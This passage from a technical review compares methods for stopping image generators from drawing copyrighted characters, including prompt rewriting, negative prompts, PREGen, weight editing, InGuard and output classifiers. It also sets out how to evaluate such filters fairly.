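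A simpler method adds the same instructions to every prompt. In *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, researchers at the insurer Munich Re asked for "an entirely original creation" with inventive shapes, different colours and fantastical clothing. With Stable Diffusion 2, this cut the share of named characters that human judges found in the pictures by 85%. With Stable Diffusion 3, it cut the share by only 8%, which is at most four of the 50 characters. The researchers suspect that the words about shapes, colours and clothing caused most of the reduction. They had tried several wordings and kept the one with the best results. If they used the same 50 characters to choose it, the reported reductions are probably overstated.

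Their measure of usefulness has a more serious flaw, because it compares each picture with keywords for the character, such as "red hat, mustache, blue overalls and white gloves" for Mario. An original plumber in a green coat would lose points for not looking like Mario, even though the safeguard should produce pictures like that.

### Negative prompts

A negative prompt lists what the picture should not contain. In the guidance formula given earlier, it takes the place of the empty prompt:

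*ε* = *ε*(negative) + *w* × [*ε*(prompt) − *ε*(negative)]

This equals *w* × *ε*(prompt) − (*w* − 1) × *ε*(negative). At the Munich Re team's guidance setting of 7.5, the two predictions have weights of 7.5 and −6.5. At the setting of 3 that the CopyCat team used for Playground, the weights are 3 and −2. Higher guidance therefore pushes the picture further from the negative prompt. (The Munich Re paper states the opposite, but its own formula gives this result.)

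The formula also explains why negative prompts do little against a named request. If both the prompt and the negative prompt are "Mario", the term in brackets is zero, and the model simply follows its prediction for "Mario". The name has to leave the prompt before a negative prompt can steer the picture away from it. The CopyCat team's results for Playground fit this explanation:

| Negative prompt | Characters when the prompt is the name | Characters when GPT-4 rewrites the prompt |
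|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" and ten keywords | 23.3 | 7.0 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Five of the ten keywords were those closest to the character's name in embedding space, and the other five were those that appeared with it most often in captions. The phrase "copyrighted character" alone didn't help, presumably because copyrighted characters have no common appearance for the model to avoid.

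The combination of rewriting, the name and ten keywords worked on other models too:

| Model | Characters before | Characters after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 30.3 | 4.3 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 33.0 | 1.7 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| PixArt-α | 24.7 | 4.7 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 33.7 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| VideoFusion (video) | 28.3 | 11.3 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

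It was much less effective for video, where 40% of the characters that had appeared before still did.

The consistency score is the probability that a vision-language model answers yes to a question such as "Does this figure show a cartoon mouse?" For comparison, Playground scored 0.33 when the researchers replaced three letters in each name at random. The increase from 0.75 to 0.81 is good evidence that users who ask for Mickey would still get a mouse, but little evidence that they would like it, because any cartoon mouse in any scene can get the maximum score. The researchers think the score rose because the rewritten prompts contained more detail.

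All of these results assume that the character to avoid is already known. Identifying it is easy when the user types a name, but hard when the request is generic. "Superhero fight scene", for example, could produce Spider-Man, Batman or Superman. Listing every known superhero in the negative prompt would probably also steer the picture away from capes, masks and muscles, which the user presumably wants.

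The closest evidence comes from an appendix in which the prompts leave out the character's name but the negative prompt includes it. With five keywords from captions, the number of characters fell from 19.7 to 12.3. With full descriptions, it fell from 21.0 to 10.3. Consistency hardly changed in either case. Even with the right name in the negative prompt, about half or more of the characters remained. Adding keywords to the negative prompt might remove more, but "red hat" would work against a user who asked for a plumber in a red hat.

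### Choosing the most generic picture

Chiba-Okabe and Su's method, PREGen, makes several pictures and shows the user the most ordinary one. It is based on the idea that copyright gives stronger protection to works that differ more from what already exists. The originality of a picture *y_i* is its average distance from the other pictures that the system made for the same request:

originality(*y_i*) = Σ *d*(*y_i*, *y_j*) / (*n* − 1), for all *j* ≠ *i*

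Here *n* is the number of pictures, and the distance *d* between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. A picture with a low value resembles the rest of the batch.

PREGen first has a language model rewrite the prompt without references to protected characters. The language model then writes 20 variations of the result, and the image model makes one picture from each, with the character's name and five keywords as the negative prompt. The system keeps the picture with the lowest originality and discards the other 19. Chiba-Okabe and Su compared it with ordinary rewriting plus the same negative prompt, using CopyCat's 50 characters:

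| Prompt | Model | No safeguard | Rewriting and negative prompt | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Playground v2.5 | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Name | PixArt-α | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Name | Stable Diffusion XL | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 50-word description | Playground v2.5 | 13.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| 50-word description | PixArt-α | 13.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50-word description | Stable Diffusion XL | 13.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

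For descriptions, the older method already removed nearly all the characters, so PREGen's advantage there is at most about one character in 50. Zero out of 50 characters is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The counts aren't comparable with those in the CopyCat paper, which reports 30.3 characters instead of 39.3 for the same names on the same unprotected model. The counts most likely differ because Chiba-Okabe and Su used GPT-4o as the judge instead of GPT-4V.

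They also measured how well each picture matched the whole prompt instead of one broad trait. For descriptions on Playground, this score fell from 0.82 without a safeguard to 0.73 with the older method and 0.69 with PREGen, while the broad consistency score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78. A picture can therefore keep the broad trait but lose many details that the user asked for, though some of that loss is unavoidable when the prompt describes a protected character.

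The selection step can make things worse for a generic request. Suppose that six of 20 pictures for "video game plumber" show Mario and the other 14 show different original plumbers. If the distance between two pictures of Mario is 0.1 and the distance between any other pair is 0.4, each Mario has an originality of

(5 × 0.1 + 14 × 0.4) / 19 ≈ 0.32

and each original plumber has 0.4. The system would choose a Mario, although 70% of the pictures don't show him, because the Marios resemble one another and the other plumbers don't. Chiba-Okabe and Su found a real example of this problem. For the prompt "an Italian plumber", their measure rated pictures of Mario as less original than the model's typical output.

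PREGen reduces how often unrequested protected characters appear by varying the prompts and using a negative prompt, but the negative prompt again requires the character's name. The method also generates 20 images and returns only the most typical one, although generating ten gave similar results. Chiba-Okabe and Su point out that always choosing the most typical image may also reinforce stereotypes.

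### Removing the character from the model

Developers can also change the image model itself. One method retrains it until its prediction for a name such as "Mario" matches its prediction for a broader phrase such as "a plumber". This is useful for open models, because people who download them can leave out a separate filter but can't easily undo a change to the weights. The choice of phrase matters for generic requests, because if the model already draws Mario for "video game plumber", matching "Mario" to that phrase would achieve very little.

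A test that uses only the character's name would miss this, and could also miss damage to other pictures. Sakurai and colleagues compared several methods of changing the weights, though only for removing nudity. One of them, AdvUnlearn, cut the share of nude pictures from 73% to 1.3% on a set of prompts designed to produce them. But on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, its ordinary pictures scored 44.6, compared with 12.9 for the researchers' own safeguard, which doesn't change the weights.

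Even a small change to an image generator's weights may change its pictures a lot. Alkhatib and colleagues reversed the signs of some weights in five image classifiers, changing the weights by no more than 2% overall, and accuracy fell by between 12% and 82%. A developer would choose the changes carefully rather than at random, but the results show why an evaluator has to test the pictures an edited model produces. Each edit may also need revising when a copyright expires or a developer signs a licence.

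### Checking the picture while the model draws it

A diffusion model's intermediate steps can reveal a character before the picture is finished. In many recent models, the network predicts a direction *v* from noise towards the finished picture. If *x_t* is the unfinished picture at time *t*, which runs from 0 to 1, an estimate of the result is

*x*(finished) ≈ *x_t* + (1 − *t*) × *v*

This works better than a text filter for generic requests, because the character can appear in the estimate even if nothing in the prompt suggests it.

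Sakurai and colleagues use such estimates to detect banned concepts. When their program finds one, it adjusts the prompt's embedding and restarts from the same noise. They tested the method on ten characters with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each picture showed the character in the prompt.

| Safeguard | Banned character recognized | Other characters recognized |
|---|---|---|
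| None | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| SAFREE, which edits the prompt's embedding | 41.0% | 74.5% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 8.5% | 63.7% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 0.0% | 62.8% |
| Sakurai and colleagues, medium effort | 4.0% | 80.1% |
| Sakurai and colleagues, high effort | 0.0% | 79.8% |

Here, damage means that banning one character stops the model from drawing another, as when a ban on Mickey Mouse spoils pictures of Elsa. This test is useful for a service that has licences for some characters, but it doesn't measure damage to original characters, which matter more to someone who makes a generic request. The judge also saw the prompt, which may have influenced its answers.

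The extra work hardly slows down harmless requests, which took about 1.9 seconds whatever the limit on restarts. With the largest limit, prompts meant to produce nudity took 7.1 seconds. It is unclear how well the method would work with a long list of characters. Banning nudity, Mickey and Elsa together left ordinary pictures about as good as before, but also banning Picasso's style worsened the quality score from 12.8 to 27.2 (lower is better).

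*InGuard* combines several of these steps. If its classifier flags a prompt for a banned character, the system removes the part of the embedding that points towards that character. About halfway through generation, a detector inspects an estimate of the finished picture and stops the process if it still finds a problem. On five open models, the results were safe for 97.9% to 98.8% of requests, compared with 97.0% to 98.8% for a conventional pair of filters, one for the prompt and one for the finished picture. The main improvement was in damage to harmless requests, which was 2.6% to 4.5% with InGuard and 9.3% to 10.6% with the conventional filters.

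These are overall figures for characters, pornography and gore, and they depend heavily on what the researchers count as safe:

- A blocked request counts as safe, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Editing the embeddings turned only 30% to 68% of unsafe pictures into safe ones, and the system has to block most of the rest to reach its overall score.
- A picture counts as unsafe only if it closely matches one of five characters. Elsa with the wrong hairstyle counts as safe, and so does a perfect Batman, who isn't on the list.
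- The same vision-language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, labelled the data and judged the results. The filter may have learned that model's mistakes, although a manual check of about 1,000 labelled images found that over 98% were correct.

The definition of damage is better than CopyCat's consistency score because it includes refusals and pictures that no longer match the prompt. But it covers only requests where the prompt and the unfiltered picture were both harmless. It leaves out prompts that look risky but would have produced an acceptable picture, which are the ones a filter is most likely to block unnecessarily.

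*InGuard*'s benchmark also can't show whether the system stops unrequested characters. Of the 7,501 prompts that didn't ask for one of the five characters, between two and five per model produced one anyway. Stopping all of them would improve the overall result by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Checking the finished picture

An output classifier checks the image after it is generated, so it doesn't rely on predicting what a prompt will produce, but it has to be designed to detect the right content. The checker that came with Stable Diffusion is designed to detect sexual content, so it doesn't block images of Mario. Hoag and colleagues cite earlier research that found this checker easy to bypass. A general vision-language model can check for characters, but this adds time. In the CopyCat experiments, GPT-4V took 3.8 seconds to check each picture, while Playground took 5.1 seconds to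 generate one.

When the classifier finds a character, the system can refuse the request or try again, and the choice greatly affects the measured result. Suppose that "video game plumber" produces Mario 80% of the time, and the classifier catches 90% of the Marios but wrongly rejects 2% of the other pictures. If the system refuses after one attempt, 8% of users get Mario, about 20% get another plumber and 72% get nothing. If it keeps trying until a picture passes, everyone gets a picture, but the share with Mario is

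0.08 / (0.08 + 0.196) ≈ 29%

and the system has to make 3.6 pictures per request on average. For a weaker anchor that produces Mario 10% of the time, only about 1% of the delivered pictures would show him. Simply trying again therefore works worst for the phrases that most need a safeguard.

If the classifier names the character it found, a better system would add that name to the negative prompt before the next attempt. This would supply the name that CopyCat and PREGen assume is already known. It should also work for "superhero fight scene", because the system has to avoid only the hero who appeared. None of the studies covered here tests exactly this combination, but Sakurai and colleagues' method similarly steers away from whichever banned concept it detects.

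### Filtering the training data

Removing characters from the training data affects users only when a new model replaces the old one. Stability AI's removal of watermarked pictures seems to have worked, but characters are harder to remove because a filter would have to recognize them in toys, costumes, birthday cakes and small posters in the background. If a dataset contains 10,000 pictures of Mario and the filter finds 95% of them, 500 remain, and the model may still learn to draw him.

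Alkhatib and colleagues got recognizable characters from a model trained on licensed data. They argue that developers should judge a model by what it produces, even after retraining it without the unwanted data. They also note that retraining is often too expensive and that developers may no longer have the complete original dataset.

To measure the effect of data filtering, a developer would need two models that differ only in the filter. Outsiders usually have to compare successive versions of a commercial model. These versions may also differ in size, captions and prompt rewriting, so a lower rate in the new version doesn't show that the data filter caused it.

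### A fair test of a filter

The evaluator should run the same requests with and without the filter, using the same random seeds where possible. The generic requests must be ones that the filter's developers haven't used. Some characters should also be missing from the development data altogether, because a filter trained on 100 phrases that lead to Mario will probably recognize another one. *InGuard* doesn't use prompts based on the same source image in both training and testing, but it uses the same five characters in both.

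The test also needs several kinds of request for which a refusal would be a mistake:

| Request | Acceptable result | What to count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Generic request | An original figure that fits the request | A protected character, a refusal or an unsuitable picture |
| Harmless lookalike | The figure as described | A refusal or an unnecessary change |
| Character in the public domain | The free version | A refusal, or a version still under copyright |
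| Licensed character | The character, within the terms of the licence | A refusal or a substitute |
| Named request for a protected character | Whatever the service's policy promises, such as an original alternative | The protected character |

*InGuard* treats SpongeBob's friend Patrick Star as harmless because he isn't one of its five banned characters. That is reasonable for testing whether a filter follows a particular list, but in a test for protected characters, an image of Patrick is a failure unless the service has a licence to use him.

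The judge should be a different model from the one the filter uses, preferably from a different developer, and people should check a random sample of the judge's answers. Otherwise, if the filter and the judge both fail to recognize Zatanna, the filter will seem to have removed her. People should also check pictures that both models accepted, because any shared mistakes would be there.

Suppose that 1,000 people each make one generic request, and the evaluator compares two filters. The results below are invented.

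| Outcome | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected character | 120 | 20 | 40 |
| Refusal | 0 | 180 | 10 |
| Original picture that doesn't suit the user | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Original picture that suits the user | 830 | 760 | 860 |

Fewer users get a suitable original picture with Filter A than with no filter. Filter B lets through twice as many protected characters as A, but it gives 100 more users a suitable original picture than A does. A single "safety rate" that counted refusals as successes would be 98% for A and 96% for B, and would not show how many users got a suitable picture.

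To fill in the last two rows, the evaluator should ask the people who wrote the requests whether they would use the picture for its intended task, without telling them which filter was used. Their answers can't replace the judge's, because a shop owner may be happy to use a picture of a mushroom design that belongs to Nintendo. After a refusal, they should be allowed to reword the request so that the evaluator can record how many attempts it takes to get a usable picture. This also tests whether the filter still works in the second or third turn of a conversation.

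The developer can then set limits for both kinds of error. Alkhatib and colleagues propose a definition with two numbers: how often a model must still give acceptable results on permitted material, and how often it must fail to produce forbidden material. For generic requests, a developer might require that at most 1% produce a protected character and at least 90% produce a suitable original picture. The developer can then apply statistical methods to a labelled sample to choose a filter setting that meets these limits with a stated level of confidence. The guarantee holds only while new requests resemble the sample, so the developer has to repeat the test when users start asking for different things or when a new film makes another character famous.
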